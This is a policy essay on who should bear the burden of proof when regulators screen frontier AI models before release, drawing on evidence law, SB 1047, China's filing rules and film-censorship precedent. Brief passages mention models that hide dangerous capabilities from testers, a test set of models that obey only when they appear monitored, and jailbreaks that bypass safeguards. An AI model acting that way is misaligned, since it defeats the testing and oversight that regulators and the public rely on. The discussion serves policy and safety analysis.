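# Who must prove what at the pre-release screening of frontier AI models

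## What a pre-release screen decides, and what a burden of proof does there

A pre-release screen is a regulator's first decision about a new frontier AI model, on whether it may go straight to release or must first undergo a longer examination. The screen is meant to be quick, and it settles only that question. Often the evidence will be too thin to settle it, and rules on the burden of proof then determine whether the developer or the regulator loses. These rules can require the developer to show that the longer examination is unnecessary, or the regulator to show that it is needed.

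The United States does not yet require pre-release screening of frontier AI models. The large American developers have agreements to submit new models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Executive Order 14409 adds a voluntary scheme. Under it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models participating developers should open to the government for up to 30 days. Members of Congress have proposed going further. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers,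 but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Who bears the burden of proof is therefore still a design choice.

### From notification to release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They used the word "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They suggest using the amount of training computation as a first filter, and they concede that their definition is too imprecise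 to serve as a legal one.

A frontier model can be safe, because a computation threshold catches large models and size is only a rough sign of danger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, lists among its main difficulties that such a threshold may filter out safe models poorly. A regulator that examined every model above the threshold at length would spend much of its effort on harmless ones, and a screen is a way to avoid that.

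The developer first notifies the regulator that it wants to release a model above the threshold and provides the information the law requires. The regulator then screens the model and either clears it for release or refers it for full review, which takes longer and goes deeper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible full review in which the regulator considers independent tests and either authorises deployment or, if the tests do not show the model to be acceptably safe, asks for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. For comparison, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a new drug, according to *Certified Safe*.

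A developer may release a model through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's own computers. The developer can later restrict or withdraw that access. Alternatively, it may publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights has the model, and no regulator can recall them, so a screening mistake is much harder to repair after a release of weights.

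A pre-release screen can be part of approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it on the basis of safety tests. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies this idea to three points at which AI developers might need approval: training, the release of weights and API access. In such a system, the screen determines how much examination each model gets. A screen could also exist in a system where developers may release models unless the regulator intervenes.

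### What "burden of proof" runs together

In the US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute over a disabled child's schooling, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished two duties that the term "burden of proof" has historically covered. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

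A screen also needs a standard of proof and a default rule. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. For a regulator that wants to refer a model, "serious doubts" is a low standard and "more likely than not" is a higher one. The default rule sets whether the model is released or held if nobody decides before the deadline.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model called Heron through an API. In the developer's own tests, Heron gives better advice on growing pathogens than the firm's previous model did, but nobody has yet observed untrained people attempting the laboratory work with its help. The law requires the developer to supply its test results, and the regulator to persuade an independent panel that Heron is more likely than not dangerous enough to need full review. If the panel has not ruled after 30 days, the developer may release the model. The panel reads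 the file within the time limit and finds the evidence evenly balanced. Heron therefore goes on sale, because the regulator has failed to persuade the panel.

Each setting can change while the others stay the same. If the regulator also had the burden of production, its staff would have to run the tests themselves within the 30 days, probably with less access than the developer has, and the panel would see less evidence. If the developer supplied the tests and also had to persuade the panel that Heron was safe, the panel would send Heron to full review on the same file, with the same doubts. If the regulator kept the burden of persuasion but had only to show serious doubts, an evenly balanced file about pathogens would presumably be enough to send Heron to full review too.

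The default rule would have made no difference to Heron, since the panel ruled in time. If the panel had missed the deadline because the regulator was short of staff or the panel could not meet, Heron would have gone on sale under a release default and been held back under a hold default, whatever the file contained. A release default can also weaken the duty to produce evidence, because a developer that hands over its results late leaves the regulator less time to review them. Drafters can prevent this by starting the review period only when the file is complete.

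Real statutes and bills also mix these settings. The US drug law of 1938, as *Certified Safe* recounts, made firms submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe one. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November 2026, is similar. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. The developer thus bears the burden of production, but it could deploy if the government missed the deadline. How strong the NSA's evidence must be before it recommends anything is a separate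 question, which the Commerce Department's rules under the bill would presumably have to address.

In court, the parties try to persuade a judge who is neither of them. At a screen, the regulator may both make the case for referral and decide it. A burden of persuasion on the regulator then requires little more than writing down its reasons, unless the developer can challenge them before a tribunal or a court. The example includes Heron's independent panel to give the burden some force.

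### Inconclusive cases

For a given body of evidence, the burden of persuasion changes the result only when the evidence is inconclusive, meaning that it shows neither danger nor safety to the required standard.

| What the evidence shows, to the required standard | If the developer must persuade | If the regulator must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Referral | Referral |
| The model is acceptably safe | Release | Release |
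| Neither (an inconclusive case) | Referral | Release |

*Schaffer* shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a close case. Brian Schaffer's parents thought their school district's education plan for him was inadequate, and they sought reimbursement for a private school. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the burden belonged to the district. The same judge reconsidered the same plan, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, as the party seeking relief.

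O'Connor nevertheless wrote that very few cases would be in equipoise, though she gave no figures. She was also writing about hearings in which parents could inspect the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation, sometimes at public expense. A pre-release screen works faster, and testing can miss a model's dangerous capabilities, so it would be rash to assume that few of its cases will be inconclusive.

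The number of cases that the burden of proof decides depends partly on the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence in the file, that a model is dangerous, and let *s* be the standard, which is the same for both parties and at least one half. A regulator that bears the burden must show that *p* is greater than *s*. A developer that bears it must show that 1 − *p*, the probability that the model is acceptably safe, is greater than *s*. The burden therefore decides every case where *p* lies from 1 − *s* to *s*. When *s* is one half, it decides only cases where *p* is exactly one half. As *s* rises, the range widens and the burden decides more cases.

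Knowing who bears the burden is not enough to tell how strict a screen is, though, because the regulator and the developer can face different standards. A screen that refers a model whenever the regulator can show serious doubts will catch some models that would pass a screen where the developer had to show that safety was more likely than not. The first screen is stricter, even though the regulator bears the burden.

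The analysis so far treats the file as fixed, but the burden of proof may change what goes into it. O'Connor acknowledged that putting the burden on school districts might lead them to put more resources into preparing their plans and presenting their evidence. A developer that expects to lose inconclusive cases might likewise run more tests before it notifies the regulator, or it might run only those most likely to reassure it.

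One party can also bear the burden at the screen and the other at full review, because the screen decides whether a model needs a closer look, while full review decides whether it is safe enough to release. A law might reasonably make the regulator give grounds for a referral and then make the developer prove safety. It could instead make the developer earn its exemption from full review, but require a regulator that wants to forbid release to prove danger. The law of evidence already allows this kind of division. O'Connor noted that courts may place the burden on the defendant for those elements of a claim that amount to defences or exemptions, while the plaintiff carries the rest.

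The ordinary legal rule doesn't settle who should bear the burden at a screen either. It generally puts the burden on the party that wants to change the present state of affairs. That party is the regulator if developers are free to release their models, and the developer if release requires clearance. A legislature therefore has to choose the starting point before the rule gives any answer.

### Errors at the screen and errors at full review

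A false negative is a dangerous model that the screen does not refer. If Heron turns out to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, its release was a false negative, and would have been one even if the 30 days had run out with no ruling. A false positive is an acceptably safe model that the screen refers. The referral delays the model's release, makes both sides pay for full review, and prevents whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

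Full review can also err, by clearing a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. If the screen had referred Heron and full review had then cleared it, the error would have occurred at full review, not at the screen. This distinction matters when comparing burdens, because a screen that refers every dangerous model prevents no harm if full review clears them all. A false positive at the screen does much less harm than a wrongful ban, since most of the harm ends when full review clears the model.

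False positives are also easier to count than false negatives. Full review will expose many false positives, because it examines the models that the screen referred. Nobody examines the rest in the same way, so a false negative may come to light only through later testing or harm. A regulator's statistics can therefore make it look needlessly cautious while omitting its worst mistakes.

### Three positions

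One position is that a model should be referred for full review unless its developer proves that the review is unnecessary. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning in several proposals to shift the burden of proof onto developers, namely that developers should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance because they know more about their models than regulators do.

The opposite position is that a model should be released unless the regulator shows cause to hold it. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes close to this, though it covers orders to halt a model and has no pre-release screen. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a release only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of very serious harm.

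The remaining position splits the burden, typically by making the developer produce the evidence and using a presumption to decide who must persuade. A presumption is a conclusion that follows from one easily observed fact unless the other side rebuts it. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) gives an example from copyright law, in which a presumption that a model has tainted training data would require its developer to produce evidence of clean sources. Under the US federal rules of evidence, the presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence, so the paper argues separately that the burden of persuasion should shift too, because only the developer holds the records.

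Much of the disagreement is about facts. Developers plainly hold more of the evidence, but it is less clear that a burden of persuasion would bring out evidence that a duty to disclose would not. If tests can rarely prove that a model is safe, putting the burden on the developer would mean referring nearly every model. Putting it on the regulator would mean referring almost none if tests can rarely prove danger. Developers may also respond to the rule by changing what they test or when they notify. Medicines, chemicals, mergers and aircraft have had screens or burdens of this sort for decades, and the three camps disagree about how far that experience applies to AI.

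## The case for making the developer prove safety

Supporters of this position argue that when the evidence leaves the regulator in doubt, the decision should go against the developer. They reason that the developer creates the risk, earns the profit if the model sells and holds most of the evidence about what the model can do.

Proponents agree much less about what the developer must show than about who bears the burden of proof. Some want the developer to show that the probability of catastrophe is very low, and others want it to show compliance with a list of requirements. They often don't specify how convincing the evidence must be.

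### From toxic substances to AI models

The argument comes from environmental policy. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters. They met to discuss the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before the science is settled. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the participants agreed that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, precautions should be taken even if some of the causal links are not fully established. In such cases, "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should bear the burden of proof.

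According to SEHN, existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt, and when damage occurred, the victims had the difficult task of proving its cause. SEHN argued that those responsible for an activity should instead have to vouch for its harmlessness. European chemicals law later adopted a related rule under the slogan "no data, no market".

The Wingspread statement sets no standard of proof and does not specify who must show that an activity threatens harm, although precaution applies only after someone has shown this. Proposals for AI usually fill this gap with a computation threshold. Every model above the threshold counts as a possible threat, so nobody has to show that a particular model threatens harm.

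People began applying the argument to AI when outside groups started testing language models for dangerous capabilities. Some people assumed that a developer could release a model if the testers found nothing wrong. Critics replied that the developer should have to produce positive evidence of safety for a government body to review. They argued that a catastrophe might be permanent, while caution would only delay the benefits of a safe model. They added that testers might miss a dangerous capability, especially if the model hid it, and would generally have less money, expertise and access than the developer.

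When releasing a dangerous model would be much worse than referring a safe one, even a small chance of danger can justify referral. Suppose that referring a model to full review has a cost *C*, including the delay, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss *L*, and that full review would catch a dangerous model with probability *q*. If the model is dangerous with probability *p*, referral prevents an expected loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so it is justified when *p* is greater than *C*/(*qL*). If *L* is 1,000 times *C* and full review catches half of all dangerous models, the screen should refer any model with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous. The evidence on Heron is evenly balanced, which puts its chance of being dangerous far above 1 in 500.

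This supports a low bar for referral, but it does not settle who should bear the burden of proof. A regulator that had only to show a 1 in 500 chance of danger would refer the same models on the same file. The case for putting the burden on the developer therefore depends more on the claims that developers have the evidence and that outside testers may not find it. If *L* is large enough, the calculation also implies that every model should go to full review, which leaves no reason to have a screen.

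### What the developer would have to show

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that the regulator list the categories of risk it cares about and set a maximum acceptable level for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities keep the risks below those levels, and a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough.

Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. The developer could support its case with evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training. It might also have to show that it protects the model's weights from theft, has a sound safety culture and can respond to an emergency.

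Some of this evidence would concern the developer's methods. For example, a developer might claim that its tools for reading a model's internal workings can detect deception. Wasil and colleagues propose testing such tools on a set of perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they appear to be monitored. The models would behave identically on the chosen inputs, so the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones using only their internal workings. A tool that failed would add little to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

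A limit of 1 in 100,000 sets how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't set a standard of proof, which is how sure the regulator must be that the risk is that low. Suppose Heron's developer put the risk at 1 in 200,000 but admitted its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Heron would pass if the regulator accepted best estimates and fail if it required high confidence. Wasil and colleagues also do not say whether their limits apply per year, per model or to everything a developer does. The nuclear rule they cite as a precedent is more definite, since it requires a reactor's design to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

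The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale reached a similar position from data protection law. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they observed that policymakers tend to presume that firms' AI is legal and to investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. They proposed reversing this presumption, which they called "unlawfulness by default". In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they developed the idea into a licensing system. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to demonstrate that the system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

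Malgieri and Pasquale also give a practical reason for acting before release. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority prohibited the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, and many users who had come to rely on them suffered distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the prohibitions were justified, but conclude that a regulator that waits until after release may do harm whether or not it then intervenes. The same could happen with a frontier model that businesses had built into their products before anyone discovered it was dangerous.

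Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal fits the screening of frontier models imperfectly, because it mostly concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring, education and border control. One of their examples is software that detects signs of Parkinson's disease in people's mouse movements. A regulator could license it for healthcare providers who would offer early diagnosis and refuse it to firms that would use the result to discriminate. The developer of a general-purpose model can't justify every use in advance, so it would have to argue from the model's capabilities. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard may not seem workable now, and suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices. They leave the grounds for refusing a licence to later work, so much of the question of how strong the developer's case must be remains open.

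The think tank Third Way's proposal is closer to current American politics. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting of frontier models and says that models that fail should not be released to the public. He was reacting partly to an export control directive of 12 June 2026, which effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. The directive came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, and Sexton objects that it was not based on a systematic evaluation. He would have either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors do the vetting. He also wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

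Sexton does not say who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. He writes that vetting should ensure that models "cannot be used to cause catastrophic harm", which suggests that somebody must establish safety. But he also writes that it should "reliably flag models capable of catastrophic harm", which suggests that the reviewer must find danger. Heron would fail under the first wording and might well pass under the second. Sexton's memo includes no separate screen, since every frontier model would get a comprehensive evaluation. It also has no rule for what happens if the reviewer runs out of time. He asks that decisions to block or release a model be time-bound and as reversible as possible, which would make wrongly holding back a safe model less damaging.

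### California's exemption

California came close to a law under which developers would have screened their own models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The draft of 20 March covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and models likely to perform about as well, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Before training such a model, the developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination".

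To make this determination, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included enabling mass casualties with biological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and account for later modifications, including any that outside experts might make. It then had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send it, with its reasons, to a new state office.

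A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it first put safeguards in place, including cybersecurity, a means of shutting the model down and a written safety protocol, and if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and see whether it could now make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model only with further safeguards, and only if no unreasonable risk remained.

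Doubt therefore led to more duties, as supporters of a developer's burden want, but the developer judged whether there was any doubt, and no official had to agree before release. The state attorney general could sue later, and an unreasonable determination gave the developer no protection. But the state would presumably have had to prove that the determination was unreasonable, because it was the party seeking relief. The draft also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model. An overconfident developer could have released a dangerous model without the extra safeguards, however strict the standard's wording.

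Amendments then weakened the requirement. An April text, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), authorised developers to make the determination instead of requiring them to consider it, and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". By June the developer needed only to give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

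Business groups still objected. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible in its newsletter (CalChamber, 2024). Its fuller argument, given in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), was that a developer could not know what a model could do until it had trained it, and could not train it until it had made the determination. This overstated the problem, at least for the March draft, which let developers train without a determination. But the chamber was right that the bill asked developers to certify the capabilities of a model that did not yet exist. Screening just before release avoids this because the developer then has a finished model to test.

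In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. It accepted the chamber's point about timing and also argued that, because the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them fully. That is an argument against having any screen, and it is hard to reconcile with the committee's remark that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might be completely harmless. Without the exemption, every covered developer would have to write a safety protocol before training, assess the model's risks before release and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor. A company well behind the frontier could presumably still argue in its risk assessment that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but it could no longer avoid the other duties by saying so in advance.

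The bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and he vetoed it later that month. His main objections were that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The exemption had already been removed from the bill, so the veto is weak evidence about whether developers should bear the burden of proof.

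### China's filing system and the Senate bill

China already makes some providers of generative AI produce evidence before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The filing is not formally a licence, but the provider needs the authorities to accept it, so in practice it works much like approval.

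TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, sets out what the assessment should contain. The provider, or a firm it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and the model must answer at least 90% of the questions drawn acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach in November 2025.

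These requirements are unusually specific about what the provider must show. But the 31 risks listed in the 2024 document mostly concern content, such as political material, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property. A model could pass by refusing politically sensitive questions and still give useful help with a pathogen. The authorities had accepted filings for more than 300 services by the end of March 2025, which shows that providers can meet a burden of proof before release. It is much weaker evidence that such a burden keeps dangerous frontier models off the market.

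In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department the information it requested. Any developer that deployed a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

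The bill would give the developer a burden of production, but would not require the model to pass the tests. It would leave the burden of persuasion to a permanent scheme that the department would propose to Congress. The two senators had gone further in a 2023 framework, which *Certified Safe* cites as support for approval regulation. The Senate referred the 2025 bill to its Commerce Committee. It has not become law, and will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

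### Is the rule a ban?

Opponents reply that nobody can prove a model safe, so a duty to prove it would amount to a ban. They may well be right if the duty means proof beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has worked out what such a proof would look like. Even Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and they found few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems.

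Supporters usually reply that developers would only have to meet a stated limit on risk, just as nuclear regulators do not ask for proof that a reactor can never fail. *Certified Safe* proposes a more practical version for AI, in which the regulator writes a list of specific requirements while the model is in training. The developer plans experiments to show that it meets each one, and runs them after training. The developer would then know in advance what it had to prove, and could not fail merely because an official remained uneasy.

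This reply works only if somebody can measure the risk or test the requirements. Engineers can estimate a reactor's chance of failure partly from the failure records of its pumps and valves, but they have no comparable record for estimating the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic. A limit of 1 in 100,000 could therefore amount to a ban if the regulator demanded high confidence, or a formality if it accepted the developer's guess. Tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and *Certified Safe* lists producing a complete set of requirements and reliable experiments among the main challenges for its scheme.

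Critics also expect developers and regulators to respond to an impossible duty in ways that do little for safety. Developers might submit thousands of pages that only large companies could afford to write. Or the regulator might settle for proof of something narrow and measurable, as China's regulator has largely done with content. High thresholds would spare small firms the paperwork. By the time SB 1047 reached the Assembly committee, for example, it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. But such thresholds would not reduce the temptation to test whatever is easiest.

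The objection has less force against a screen than against full review, because at the screen the developer has to show only that full review is unnecessary. It can often do this by comparison, for example by showing that a new model is no better at biology or hacking than one that has already passed full review, and that its safeguards are at least as strong. The regulator could accept this without deciding exactly how likely a catastrophe is. Similarly, under the March draft of SB 1047, a developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities did not have to show that its safeguards would contain them.

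But this kind of comparison will rarely help a developer's most capable new model, which is the one most likely to be dangerous. Heron would fail because it gives better advice on growing pathogens than its predecessor does. A screen that puts the burden on the developer would probably refer most such models to full review and clear mainly weaker models and minor updates. Referral is not a ban if full review ends within a reasonable time and some models pass, but the delay could still be expensive. Sexton notes that frontier models ship on a timescale of months, so a review as long as the FDA's six to ten months for a new drug might last until the developer had a successor ready. And if no developer can meet the standard at full review, a lighter burden at the screen only moves the ban to that stage.

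## The case for making the regulator show cause

Supporters of this position want release to be the default. Most accept that some models may be too dangerous to release, but they think the government should have to show which ones.

Those who would put the burden on the regulator disagree about what it should have to do before it holds a model. Some would require only written reasons and a right of appeal, while others would make the regulator persuade a judge. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, has proposed a system in which the regulator could not hold a model at all.

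### What it costs to hold a safe model

Delaying a useful model's release keeps it from the people who would use it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that helps attackers find flaws in software also helps defenders find and repair them. The US government's restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 set back the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Critics of slow drug approval make a similar point about patients waiting for a treatment.

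Delay may also help foreign competitors. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence company RANE, warns that limits on releasing American models could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell rival ones. Delaying an American model would also prevent less harm if a rival would soon release an equally dangerous one.

This raises the probability of danger at which a referral is worth its cost. In the earlier calculation that threshold was *C*/(*qL*), the cost of a referral divided by the loss that full review could be expected to prevent. If stopping this particular model would prevent only a share *r* of that loss, the threshold becomes *C*/(*qrL*). With the earlier figures, it rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 when *r* is one tenth. When the evidence in a file is evenly balanced, the probability of danger is still far above both thresholds.

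Release is the better choice on such a file only if *qrL* is less than twice *C*. Someone might believe this if they thought a dangerous model would do only moderate damage or that delay was very expensive. But lost benefits alone don't justify releasing every inconclusive model if the possible loss is anything like 1,000 times the cost of a referral.

Supporters also worry that only large companies could afford to prove their models safe. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that audits and pre-release evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier, though she adds that the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would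 create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

A startup would pay much of this cost under either burden, though, because it would still have to supply evidence. Bearing the burden of persuasion as well hurts it mainly when inconclusive evidence leads to a long delay. A large company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a startup with only one model may run out of money.

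The developer also has the harder thing to prove, because even thousands of failed attacks don't show that a model's safeguards can't be bypassed, whereas one successful attack shows that they can. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic still expects somebody to find one eventually, and suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant.

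A screen that required developers to rule out every jailbreak would refer every model, though having to show only that risk is below a stated limit would be less demanding. The regulator's task can also be hard, because a demonstration can prove that a jailbreak exists without proving how much harm someone could do with it.

### Political discretion

Some supporters worry more about the power that screening gives officials than about the harm done by too much caution. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a White House that vets models before release can extract concessions from developers because it can block their revenue. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict free speech.

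*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, raises similar fears. It describes hypothetical cases in which the administration secretly demands changes to what a model will say, or holds up one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Such cases show why people with opposite politics might want the same limit on the government.

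Putting the burden of persuasion on the developer makes this kind of abuse easier to hide. If most files are inconclusive, an official can refuse almost any model and say, truthfully, that its developer has not proved it safe. An official who has to show cause must name a danger and produce evidence of it, and a court can check both. However, an official could still clear a friendly company's dangerous model as a favour, because nobody has to justify a release.

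The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

### The film censor's burden

American law has long had a rule of this kind for film censorship. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but a court convicted him anyway. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

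Under Maryland's law, if the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and persuade a judge that the film was lawful. The exhibitor could not show it until the case ended, however long that took. In the one reported case that the parties mentioned, the first court decision took four months and final victory on appeal took six.

Justice William Brennan wrote that a state could still require exhibitors to submit films in advance, but that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film was not protected by the First Amendment. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor had to license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court ruled could only preserve the status quo, and the court had to rule promptly. Brennan reasoned that a censor may care less than a court about free expression because the censor's job is to censor. If delay or expense kept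 exhibitors from seeking review, the censor's decision would in practice be final.

Even under this kind of screen, Heron's developer would have to submit the model and keep it off the market briefly while the regulator examined it. The regulator would then either clear Heron or ask a judge to order full review. If the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, Heron would go on sale. Anthropic's draft bill follows a similar pattern and would also require the government to go to a judge.

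The comparison with film has limits. A judge can watch a film in an evening, but a ruling on Heron would require expert testimony about laboratory work and about tests that the two sides might interpret differently. A quick ruling would more likely be wrong, and mistakenly clearing a model that helps somebody start an epidemic does far more damage than mistakenly clearing an obscene film.

Courts can consider the size of the danger, though. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government had to justify the order, and it succeeded partly because wrongly allowing publication might have contributed to nuclear war. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information. The case suggests that a government that bears the burden of proof can still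 win on uncertain evidence if the stakes are high enough, although the order may not keep the information secret for long.

### Is releasing a model speech?

*Freedman* would bind an AI regulator only if releasing a model were speech protected by the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether it is. The closest lower-court decisions concern ordinary computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel reviewed export rules that required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before putting encryption source code online. The panel treated the code as speech and held that the licensing system lacked the safeguards *Freedman* requires. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before those judges reached a decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*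 (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

These courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and a training process, not a person, sets their values. But researchers publish weights and learn from studying them, so a court might still regard publishing weights as scientific communication.

API access looks more like a service than speech, though customers mostly receive text. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

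Even if releasing a model is speech, *Freedman* might not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without following the *Freedman* procedure, because the permit rules had nothing to do with what people said there. A regulator would presumably argue that a screen is similar because it tests what a model can do, not what opinions it expresses. Heron's developer could reply that the supposed danger is what Heron tells people about pathogens.

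Both arguments are reasonable, so it would be unwise to design a screen that depends on either one winning. Congress could also adopt the *Freedman* procedure by statute because it thought the procedure sensible, whether or not the Constitution requires it.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that combines mandatory testing with the developer's freedom to release. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work and how risky the deployed system would be. Clear thresholds would determine when a later version needed a new evaluation.

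This is a duty to provide access, which is close to a burden of production. Every model above the threshold gets the same evaluation, so there is no separate screen. OpenAI also gives no date by which the duty must begin, so the evaluation might never become mandatory if Congress never gave CAISI enough staff.

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish CAISI's findings with its own response. Neither side would bear a burden of persuasion, because the regulator would have no decision to make. Even if CAISI proved beyond doubt that Heron could help a novice build a biological weapon, the evaluation requirement would not stop the developer from releasing it. The proposal would restrict the regulator much more than *Freedman* restricts a censor, who can stop a film with a good case.

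OpenAI relies on other pressures to restrain developers. It accepts annual independent audits, penalties for breaking safety obligations and liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. These would give a company good reasons to take a warning seriously. But as Khan points out, a lawsuit does not undo a catastrophe, and publishing a warning does not prevent the release.

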